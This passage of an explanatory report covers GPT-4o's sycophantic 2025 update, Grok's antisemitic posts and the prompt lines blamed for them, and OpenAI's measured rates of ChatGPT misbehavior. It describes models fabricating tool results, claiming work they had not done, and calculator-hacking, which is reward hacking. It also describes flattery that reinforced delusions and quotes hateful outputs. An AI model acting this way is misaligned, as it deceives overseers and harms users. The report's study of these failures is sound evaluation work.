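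In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler argues that OpenAI had not run the right tests. Suitable tests existed, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A single test might still have missed the problem. *Syco-bench*, a benchmark that the developer Tim Duffy released around the time of the rollback, has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend, copies the user's position, favors ideas attributed to the user, or plays along with delusions. Scores on these tests correlate only weakly across models, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

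OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### What the rollback restored

The rollback removed the worst version but probably did not eliminate the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Altman had already complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says OpenAI returned to a version from November 2024. The March version seems more likely, because OpenAI said it had restored the previous version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on company insiders.

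Outsiders had only about four days to test the April update, so good independent comparisons with neighboring versions are scarce. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early live tests, sycophancy in the main version of GPT-5 was lower than in GPT-4o by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Neither table specifies which version of GPT-4o was the baseline, so the figures don't show how sycophantic the April update was.

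Some users disliked the improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten people's rapport with the chatbot and could not follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users. The company had changed its tests since April, but its incentives were much the same. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5%.

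### Sycophancy in later assistants

Other companies' models are sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions on average 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

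This could overstate the problem, since a forum's verdict isn't always right. But when the researchers gave the models statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto other work, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

Rates of sycophancy are also high in tests with longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 constructed scenarios, and failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the graders cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that checks only one reply would miss much of the sycophancy.

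*FIGS* tested a system prompt that asked for a more factual style. The prompt made every model less sycophantic, which fits the quick effect of OpenAI's prompt change. But the models also withheld support more often from people who deserved it, and 51% of these new failures were severe. Without the prompt, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model, but it also failed most often (26.4% of the time) in scenarios where the user's feelings or decisions merited validation.

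A model can also become too stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred less to users also tended to be less willing to revise their answers when given other information. This held for proprietary and open-weight models, and for several ways of reducing sycophancy. The proposed explanation is that deference to users is partly an instance of a general tendency to take up new information in a conversation. A good sycophancy test therefore has to include cases where the user is right.

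### Effects on users' decisions

Cheng and colleagues also studied how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a model about as sycophantic as leading commercial ones, and the rest to a model modified to be less so. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

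These effects persisted after the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people. But the experiments measured intentions after a short exchange, so they don't show whether anyone later lost a friend.

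In a larger experiment with more reassuring results, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) gave 1,500 participants tasks such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices were about as far apart as without any chatbot.

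The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, more sycophancy led to worse results. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, so their results don't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison with no chatbot, but mostly for economic choices rather than quarrels or personal crises.

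Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount the flattery they are used to and are misled mainly when a chatbot exceeds it. If so, a sudden increase like the one in April 2025 would be more harmful than a constant level of sycophancy, at least until users adjusted. The researchers tested 102 other models and found that all were sycophantic, but found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

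They also found that participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one, whereas users in OpenAI's A/B tests had preferred the sycophantic update. Other changes in OpenAI's update, including changes to memory, may explain the preference. Users may also enjoy extra praise in a friendlier style but not a chatbot that simply argues harder for their side.

### How widely the shift and the harm spread

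The update replaced the default model for everyone, and the new reward could affect training on every kind of request. A reward can also change behavior outside its intended setting. For example, a reward meant for a single personality setting spread goblin metaphors through the GPT-5 models. The complaints also suggest a broad shift, since people reported excessive praise in conversations about business plans, intelligence and photography. ChatGPT called one user who had recognized a photographer's style "an absolute bloodhound of beauty".

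But the same change in rewards may not affect all conversations equally. In the candle example, the flattering answer scored higher because the honest one was unwelcome. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, both the primary signal and the user ratings favor the correct answer, so changing their weights makes little difference. The model could still add a compliment with almost no loss of accuracy. The change in tone should therefore be widespread, while the bad advice should be more concentrated in conversations where people want approval.

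Data from another company's assistant supports the second half of this prediction. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sorted 37,657 real conversations by topic and graded them for sycophancy. The rate was 9% overall, 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Spirituality was therefore about four times the overall rate and relationships about three times. These differences are substantial but much smaller than the hundredfold ratios of a sharply concentrated failure. The data also comes from Claude a year later, so it is only a rough guide to GPT-4o.

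Serious harm seems to have affected fewer users than sycophancy did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. Most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users evidently had no such crisis. But the cases extend well beyond the last week of April, so they can't be used to measure the update's effect. Reporters also find such cases through families, lawsuits and users who contact them, which leaves out people who never connected their troubles with the chatbot.

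A model can flatter everyone equally and still harm one group far more than others. Mental health professionals told the reporters that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. For example, if 10% of users belonged to this group and accounted for 80% of the serious harm, the rate of serious harm would be 36 times as high among them as among other users. The milder effects that Cheng and colleagues measured, such as being less willing to apologize, would still affect a much wider range of users.

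OpenAI could distinguish between these possibilities by replaying a random sample of conversations from before the update with both the April version and the one it replaced. Reviewers would grade the replies for sycophancy without knowing which version wrote them, then compare the increase by topic, conversation length and whether memory was on. A similar increase everywhere would indicate a diffuse shift, and a much larger increase in personal advice would indicate a concentrated shift. The company has since measured how often ChatGPT mishandles emotional reliance, but it has not published this comparison for the April update.

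Measuring the harm would also require data about what happened to users. OpenAI could use the A/B test, in which some people received the new version while similar people kept the old one, to check whether signs of distress became more common in the first group. But such signs are rare. In a later sample, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 70 people in a test group of 100,000. A test of that size could detect a doubling but would probably miss a 20% increase.

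## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories about Jews on Musk's social network, X. xAI blamed the posts on a few lines of text, whereas OpenAI had blamed GPT-4o's flattery mostly on training.

Users on X can tag @grok under a post, often with a question such as "is this real?", and the bot replies publicly with a short post. They can also talk to Grok in a private tab. According to xAI, a code update accidentally added old instructions to the public bot's input, and this cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The evidence mostly supports xAI's account of what triggered the antisemitic posts, but the model probably mattered more than the company suggested.

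### From the holiday weekend to the apology

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company also edited Grok's published system prompt on GitHub. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The line required such claims to be well substantiated, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. A programmer who spoke to Fortune (2025) dated a prompt change to Monday, July 7, so there may have been more than one edit.

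The first complaints were about partisanship. One user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, and Grok answered that it would, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that runs before a post reaches the bot. The update added outdated instructions that the company had not meant to use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update, xAI switched the bot off on X. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the private tab kept working. That night xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the public prompt. For a while the X bot either didn't respond or replied only with images.

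Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he introduced a new model, Grok 4, the same day. On July 12, xAI apologized for "horrific behavior", published the added instructions and turned the bot back on.

Grok's own explanations of its posts are of little use, because a chatbot cannot reliably determine which version of itself wrote a post, or why. Grok called the posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it also described its use of the name "MechaHitler" as "pure satire".

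### What users asked and what Grok added

The clearest case of antisemitism that no user had asked for began with a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a young woman reacted to a sexist comment about women in the military. A user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg and said she had celebrated the deaths of children in recent Texas floods. It then used a phrase from an antisemitic meme to comment on her surname. Neither the question nor the sexist comment mentioned Jews or the floods. The name came from a troll account that had posted about the floods to make people angry.

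When another user asked what Grok was implying, it claimed that radical leftists often had Jewish surnames, and it later listed several more such surnames. An ordinary reader of the thread might well have asked the same question, and asking for an explanation isn't baiting.

Other users asked leading questions. One told Grok to pick somebody from 20th-century history to handle "this problem", and it chose Hitler. When a user asked why he would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and presented the thoroughness as an advantage. The first question invited a provocative answer, but asking a loaded question doesn't bypass any safeguard, and Grok could easily have named somebody else.

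In an exchange about Hollywood, someone posted that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok, "once I know what?" Grok listed supposed propaganda, including anti-white stereotypes. Another user then asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. That question steered the conversation toward a group, but Grok had already introduced the idea of a hidden agenda.

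Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes a thread with the same mixture. A user asked for a joke about the Holocaust being "old news", and Grok wrote one. Later in the thread, it used the number 88, neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without prompting. Engadget also found that Grok brought up Steinberg in other posts where nobody had mentioned her.

Grok seems to have taken the name "MechaHitler", a character from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, from a trick question that offered it a choice of names. The essay *No Grok No* argues that the question wasn't much of a trick and that no other language model would have fallen for it. Grok also added a boast about being efficient and unyielding.

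Some of the offensive posts had nothing to do with Jews. Grok published violent sexual fantasies about members of the public and insulted Polish politicians. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Grok also insulted Turkey's president and his late mother, and that a Turkish court restricted access to its content. This range suggests that whatever went wrong weakened Grok's restraint in general, rather than only giving it one false belief.

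When xAI shut the bot down, it cited "increased abusive usage", and Musk's remark about compliance also put much of the responsibility on users. Baiting explains many of the quoted exchanges reasonably well, but not the reply to "Who is this lady?" However, *No Grok No* points out that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so an exchange that looks innocent in a screenshot may have been engineered. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Steinberg thread.

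### How the added instructions could have this effect

The update added eleven instructions. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablation experiments, which remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines and published their wording, but not the experimental results.

One line instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This makes offending certain people sound like a virtue, though it doesn't ask for bigotry, and so weakens a common reason for refusing to write something hateful. The line also describes a character. People who boast online about offending the politically correct sometimes go on to write bigoted things, and a model trained on their posts may do the same.

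Another line told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in its response. This instruction is harmless when Grok replies to a friendly post about football, but when it replies to a hateful post, the instruction amounts to a request for more hate. Grok's earlier replies are also part of the thread, so one bad reply makes the next more likely. Microsoft had described a similar mirroring of users' tone in Bing Chat, but as an unintended side effect.

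The remaining line told Grok to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat information already in the post. A reply to a hateful post that matches its tone but can't repeat its content has to add something, and a more extreme version of the same idea is an easy addition. xAI did not state this last step. It said the three lines made Grok put an engaging answer ahead of its "core values" in some circumstances and reinforced hate speech already in a thread.

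An instruction that xAI did not blame may help to explain the Steinberg reply. Under it, Grok "must mention" any news or backstory related to a post. This may be why a user who asked for a name also got an irrelevant story about the Texas floods, but it does not explain the comment about Steinberg's surname.

Grok also matched its users' tone outside those 16 hours. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people then reviewed them all. Before a toxic reply, the user had usually asked Grok to play a character or sworn at it, and Grok had adopted the same style. In one case, it correctly answered a question about boiling meat but used the user's profane language. The tone-matching instruction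 may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency.

### Whether the model played a part

xAI called the cause independent of the model. It may have meant only that it changed some code on July 7 but not the model, which is plausible. The phrase could also mean that another well-trained model would have written similar posts under the same instructions, but xAI offered no evidence for that.

The strongest evidence for a cause outside the model is that the behavior ended once xAI removed the instructions. The company said it confirmed the fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered bad replies. It also said that no other service built on a Grok model was affected, and *No Grok No* reports that the private version behaved normally. If the public and private versions used the same model, its training alone can't have caused the posts. But people in the private tab weren't asking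 about hostile public threads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

The timing of the recovery is also weak evidence about the cause, because xAI made several changes between July 8 and July 12. It deleted the old instructions, removed the line about political incorrectness, rebuilt the surrounding software and released a new model. Any of these could have contributed. The ablations would be better evidence because they changed one thing at a time, but outsiders can't check them.

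Some of the bad replies may predate the update. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database described the Hitler posts as the latest of several hateful replies "in recent days". If some replies did come before the update, xAI's explanation covers the worst part of the episode but not its beginning, and the weekend's prompt change or an unannounced change to the model is more likely to have contributed.

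Several critics suspected that the problem lay in the model itself. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4 and that fixing it would probably require retraining, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes a clue that points the same way. Early in the episode, Grok answered a question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 later turned out to consult Musk's opinions. Others speculated that xAI had trained Grok on replies to a June post in which Musk asked users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements. Musk had said he would use the replies for training, but nobody has shown that the July model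 was trained on them.

*No Grok No* argues that the public line about political incorrectness could not have caused the posts on its own, and that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had no similar effect. This is a reasonable guess, but the essay appeared before xAI revealed the eleven added instructions, which were much more provocative than the public line.

Musk weakened his company's account on July 12, the day of the apology. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but Maginative quotes him as saying there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large pre-trained model underneath the chatbot. This contradicts the idea that the model was irrelevant, but it doesn't prove that xAI misidentified what changed on July 7, because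 Musk was talking about Grok's politics in general and perhaps about Grok 4.

An experiment on other models shows how a prompt and training can work together. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that had learned during training to take on the persona of Hitler. Without a system prompt, they identified as Hitler in 31% of cases. The rate rose to 69% with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and fell to zero with a prompt to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The harmless line about humor raised the rate only because the models had already learned the persona in training. Someone who saw only the effect of changing the prompt might wrongly blame the prompt alone.

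To test whether Grok's training contributed to the posts, researchers could run several companies' models on the same X threads, with and without the eleven instructions. If only Grok praised Hitler, its training would be part of the cause. xAI varied the instructions in its ablations but, as far as the company has said, did not vary the model.

The code update most likely triggered the worst posts, and Grok's training most likely made them unusually easy to trigger. The instructions called for offense and imitation but not for content about Hitler, so that content had to come from the model, the thread or pages that Grok had retrieved. Retrieval may have mattered more than usual that week. A tester quoted in *No Grok No* noted that an earlier prompt change had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results.

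### Follow-up faults in Grok 4

Grok 4 soon had two related problems, which Willison (2025) documents from xAI's announcement and published prompts. In one, a user asked Grok for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the internet, found the viral posts about MechaHitler, and answered "MechaHitler." The bot had been offline for a few days, but a different model was now picking up the same content from coverage of the July 8 posts.

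Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when users asked for its own. When users asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or the New York mayoral race, it looked up Musk's posts. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that because xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk might have said.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's views depended on the exact wording of the question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found that a question beginning "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" produced a more detailed answer with a range of sources. Testers found no instruction telling Grok to consult Musk, and its written reasoning suggested that the behavior arose without one. If so, training can give Grok politically embarrassing habits that the prompt doesn't call for.

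xAI nevertheless fixed both problems by editing the prompt. One new line said that responses must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. These edits could stop the searches without changing whatever had made the model inclined to run them.

Grok later made the opposite mistake. Futurism reports that when shown a photo of a cloudy sky captioned "everywhere you go, they follow", Grok said the picture appeared to be an antisemitic dog whistle. This could be an overcorrection for the July posts, but a single example can't establish that.

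### How far each prompt change reached

Grok's prompt had caused problems twice before in 2025. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. When one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok wrote about attacks on white farmers and didn't mention baseball.

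xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM on May 14, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted by Gruber (2025). Researchers later reproduced these replies by changing the prompt alone, as Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) report in *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized*. That makes the prompt a sufficient cause in May. It is weaker evidence about July, because telling a model what to say requires much less from the model than telling it to be offensive.

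All three changes applied to every reply the bot wrote while they were active, but they affected very different conversations.

| 2025 | What the added text asked for | Where the bad replies appeared |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump | Questions about who spreads misinformation |
| May | Give a set response on one political topic | Posts on many unrelated subjects |
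| July | Don't fear giving offense, match the post's tone | Mostly political or hostile threads |

The May failure was the most diffuse of the three because the unwanted content appeared regardless of the question, whereas in July it usually depended on the question. *When AI goes full Nazi*, by OHPI, an Australian institute that monitors online hate, says Grok produced antisemitic content "in response to any related prompt". That would mean a very high rate in conversations about Jews or Hitler, although the institute gives no count. On other topics, Grok still wrote normal replies, including one critical of Trump that said he had gutted the National Weather Service. One person quoted in *No Grok No* scanned Grok's posts for ten minutes and found some she disliked, but nothing as bad as the MechaHitler posts.

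Grok probably had another post's tone to match in more than a tiny share of its exchanges. In 169,137 exchanges from before the incident, *Asking Grok* (2026) identified 69,157 different posts to which users had directed the bot's attention. Migliarini and colleagues found that people often used it to settle arguments about elections, wars and vaccines. An instruction to mirror a post is riskier in a bot used this way than in a private assistant that mostly helps with email.

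Nobody has published the share of Grok's replies that were antisemitic. *Asking Grok* collected 452,045 replies from a period of less than three months, but its data ends on May 28, before the July posts. The collection was only a sample, so the true volume must have been higher. Even at the sampled rate, Grok would have posted about 3,600 replies in 16 hours, far more than journalists quoted.

The larger collection by Migliarini and colleagues includes July but can't show how common the antisemitic replies were. That month they sampled only about 150 conversations per six-hour period, half their usual number, or roughly 400 over the 16 hours. If 1% of conversations had contained an antisemitic reply, the sample would have included about four, minus any that xAI had already deleted. None of the 366 replies they flagged fell into the classifier's category for attacks on identity groups, so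 the dataset evidently misses the best-known posts. They warn that deletions make their overall rate of 0.09% a lower bound. xAI has the complete logs, including the deleted posts, but has not released a figure.

### Prompt controls after the incident

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to prevent employees from changing them without review. In the July failure, the old instructions reached the model through other code, so someone reading the published prompt on the morning of July 8 would not have known that Grok was following them.

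xAI said that it normally tests new versions of the bot before release, including against the kinds of users found on X. It did not say whether the July 7 update went through those tests. If it did, the tests missed a problem that users found within hours. If it didn't, the company was treating a change to the model's instructions as routine software maintenance. In July it promised additional monitoring and new checks before release, and again said it would publish the bot's prompt.

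In 2026 the repository of Grok's prompts is still public, and the developer is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company also released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, after changing how the tool retained users' data, as Willison describes. Outsiders can therefore inspect more of Grok Build than its prompts, but the bot that answers people on X is a separate product. There is little public evidence about the review process for that bot. The repository shows the instructions that the company chooses to publish, and outsiders would need the full input the bot receives with each post to verify that nothing else reaches the model.

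## Rates of misbehavior measured in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published failure rates for some of its more recent models. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues reported how often ChatGPT showed 20 kinds of misbehavior, including misstating what its tools had done and claiming to have finished work it hadn't, based on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Nobody has published such rates for Bing Chat, GPT-4o's April update or Grok's July posts.

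In GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the most common of these behaviors occurred in only about 1 in 300 replies. The rates show which failures were common and how their frequency changed between models, but they aren't broken down by topic or user, so they are only indirect evidence of where the failures were concentrated.

### How deployment simulation works

The conversations come from four of ChatGPT's reasoning models, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded them, using separate instructions for each category of misbehavior. It read a conversation and decided whether the last reply showed the behavior.

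The main purpose of the study was to forecast these rates before a release. Staged tests are a poor guide to them, so OpenAI reuses old conversations in a method it calls deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the new replies, and search them for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.

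For example, GPT-5.4 answered messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. It misstated or invented tool results in about 198 of every 100,000 replies, and OpenAI used this rate as its forecast. After the release, OpenAI applied the same grader to real GPT-5.4 conversations and found about 207 per 100,000.

The simulated conversations also look realistic to GPT-5.2. When asked to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.12% of the simulated ones as tests, close to its rate for real conversations.

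The simulation regenerates only one reply, so the rest of the conversation still contains the old model's replies. It could therefore miss a new model's tendency to become hostile over many turns, as Bing Chat sometimes did, because the earlier replies would come from a calmer model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but a benefit would appear only if the models they tested had failures that build up in this way.

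### Accuracy and the calculator hacking miss

The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A true rate of 10 per 100,000 might therefore be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

In the disallowed-content categories, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

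The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the actual rate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It was mainly useful for rates that changed substantially, where it was closer in 8 of 11 categories. The researchers finalized their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes.

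The worst miss involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behavior in the study. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking. If a training system counts any use of the browser as a search, for instance, the model earns the same credit for a trivial sum as for real research.

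OpenAI established only after releasing GPT-5.1 that an automated search of simulated conversations with the model would have found the problem before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have given a closer estimate, off by a factor of about three.

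To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference explained most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspected that they had generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and said they had since fixed this, but they did not report which detail mattered. A behavior that nearly vanishes when the surrounding software changes probably depends on fairly specific conditions.

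Realistic tools are even harder to provide for coding agents, which may depend on hundreds of tool results. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. A separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees therefore used another model to simulate the tools. This model had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original session and a database of past tool results. When a judge had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

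### Rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

The table gives the measured rates in real conversations, per 100,000 replies, for the eight categories of misaligned action.

| Category | What the model does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States something as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented completion | Claims to have done the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
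| Concealed uncertainty | Gives doubtful or partial information as if it were certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claimed real-world experience | Claims to have lived through events, owned things or known people | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Needless confirmation | Asks for confirmation or clarification it doesn't need instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
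| Claimed background work | Says it is still working on something when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | Does arithmetic with the browser tool while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The category rates add up to 0.95% for GPT-5.2 and 1.13% for GPT-5.4. The share of replies with any misbehavior is lower if some replies belong to more than one category. Lying about tools, the category closest to o3's invented actions, accounts for 80% of the increase in the total.

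These totals are lower than the 2.1% of GPT-5's responses that OpenAI's earlier monitor flagged as deceptive. But the earlier monitor used a different definition, and nobody has applied it to the same conversations, so the difference doesn't show that deception became less common.

Honest mistakes are much more common than any of these behaviors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, shows that 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22.0% of o3's contained at least one major incorrect claim. Even the lower figure is about 15 times GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts. So most false statements that ChatGPT users encounter are probably errors that the model gave no sign of recognizing.

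The increase in lying about tools seems to come from the new model rather than a change in what people asked. When the simulation gave GPT-5.4 the kinds of requests that GPT-5.2 had received, the rate was 198.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate in real traffic. Part of the increase could be an artifact if the grader raised more false alarms about GPT-5.4's replies than about GPT-5.2's.

Fabricated facts increased by only about a fifth. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 because of a transcription error, which would have made the increase look fourfold. They found the mistake after seeing the results, and correcting it made their method look worse.

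Eleven other categories cover disallowed content, and their rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 310 per 100,000 replies. The most common were sexual content (110.2), harassment (63.4) and hate (39.0). The table omits these categories because users may have asked for much of this material.

Two of these categories can easily involve a user who isn't trying to get anything forbidden. Emotional reliance, in which the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 32.1 in GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast a slight fall, to 10.6. Replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2, but the first figure is based on only about seven replies, so the increase could be due to chance.

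The last of the 20 categories covers mentions in a model's reasoning that it is being tested. These aren't misbehavior in themselves, and their rate fell from 10.3 to 2.2.

### Indirect evidence about spread

If every GPT-5.4 reply were equally likely to contain a lie about tools, a user who received 100 replies would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one. If the lies occurred mainly when a search failed, heavy users of search would see them often and people who rarely used it almost never would.

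The definitions partly explain why misbehavior is concentrated in certain kinds of requests. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool and something to calculate. If, hypothetically, 1% of all replies were to such requests, the overall rate of 0.035% would mean a rate of about 3.5% among them. Claims of background work also make little sense after a question that the model can answer at once.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools became three times as common, while claims of background work fell by half and concealed uncertainty hardly changed. This suggests that the categories are separate habits, since rates caused by a general tendency to deceive should have risen or fallen together. Forecasts for later models were mixed too. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's review of the GPT-5.5 system card, notes more overconfident answers and more claims of human experience, but fewer invented tool results.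 In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI forecast about 30% less misrepresented completion and 10% less concealed uncertainty than in GPT-5.5.

Separate habits can still be diffuse, so the mixed changes don't show where any of them occurs. Some of the forecast changes could also be due to chance. OpenAI applied a lenient statistical test to many categories, and with ten categories, the test would find about one change on average even if nothing had changed.

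Week-to-week variation under a single model is also hard to interpret, because users' requests and OpenAI's system prompts may both have changed. For the rarer categories, much of the variation may be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, which would contain only about four claims of background work, so a change from two one week to six the next would be unremarkable. The same sample would contain about 70 fabricated facts a week, so a threefold change in that category would need another explanation.

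A more direct test is to keep the model fixed and change the conversations. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's time and on later ones from its own. The rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. This doesn't show whether the failures are diffuse, occurring at about the same rate whatever people ask, or concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. A concentrated failure would also have a stable rate if those kinds of conversation made up the same share of traffic in both periods. The periods were only about two months apart, and people probably used ChatGPT for much the same things in January as in March.

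### Repeating the study with public conversations

A test with a larger change in the conversations gives better evidence. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users shared their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rates of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

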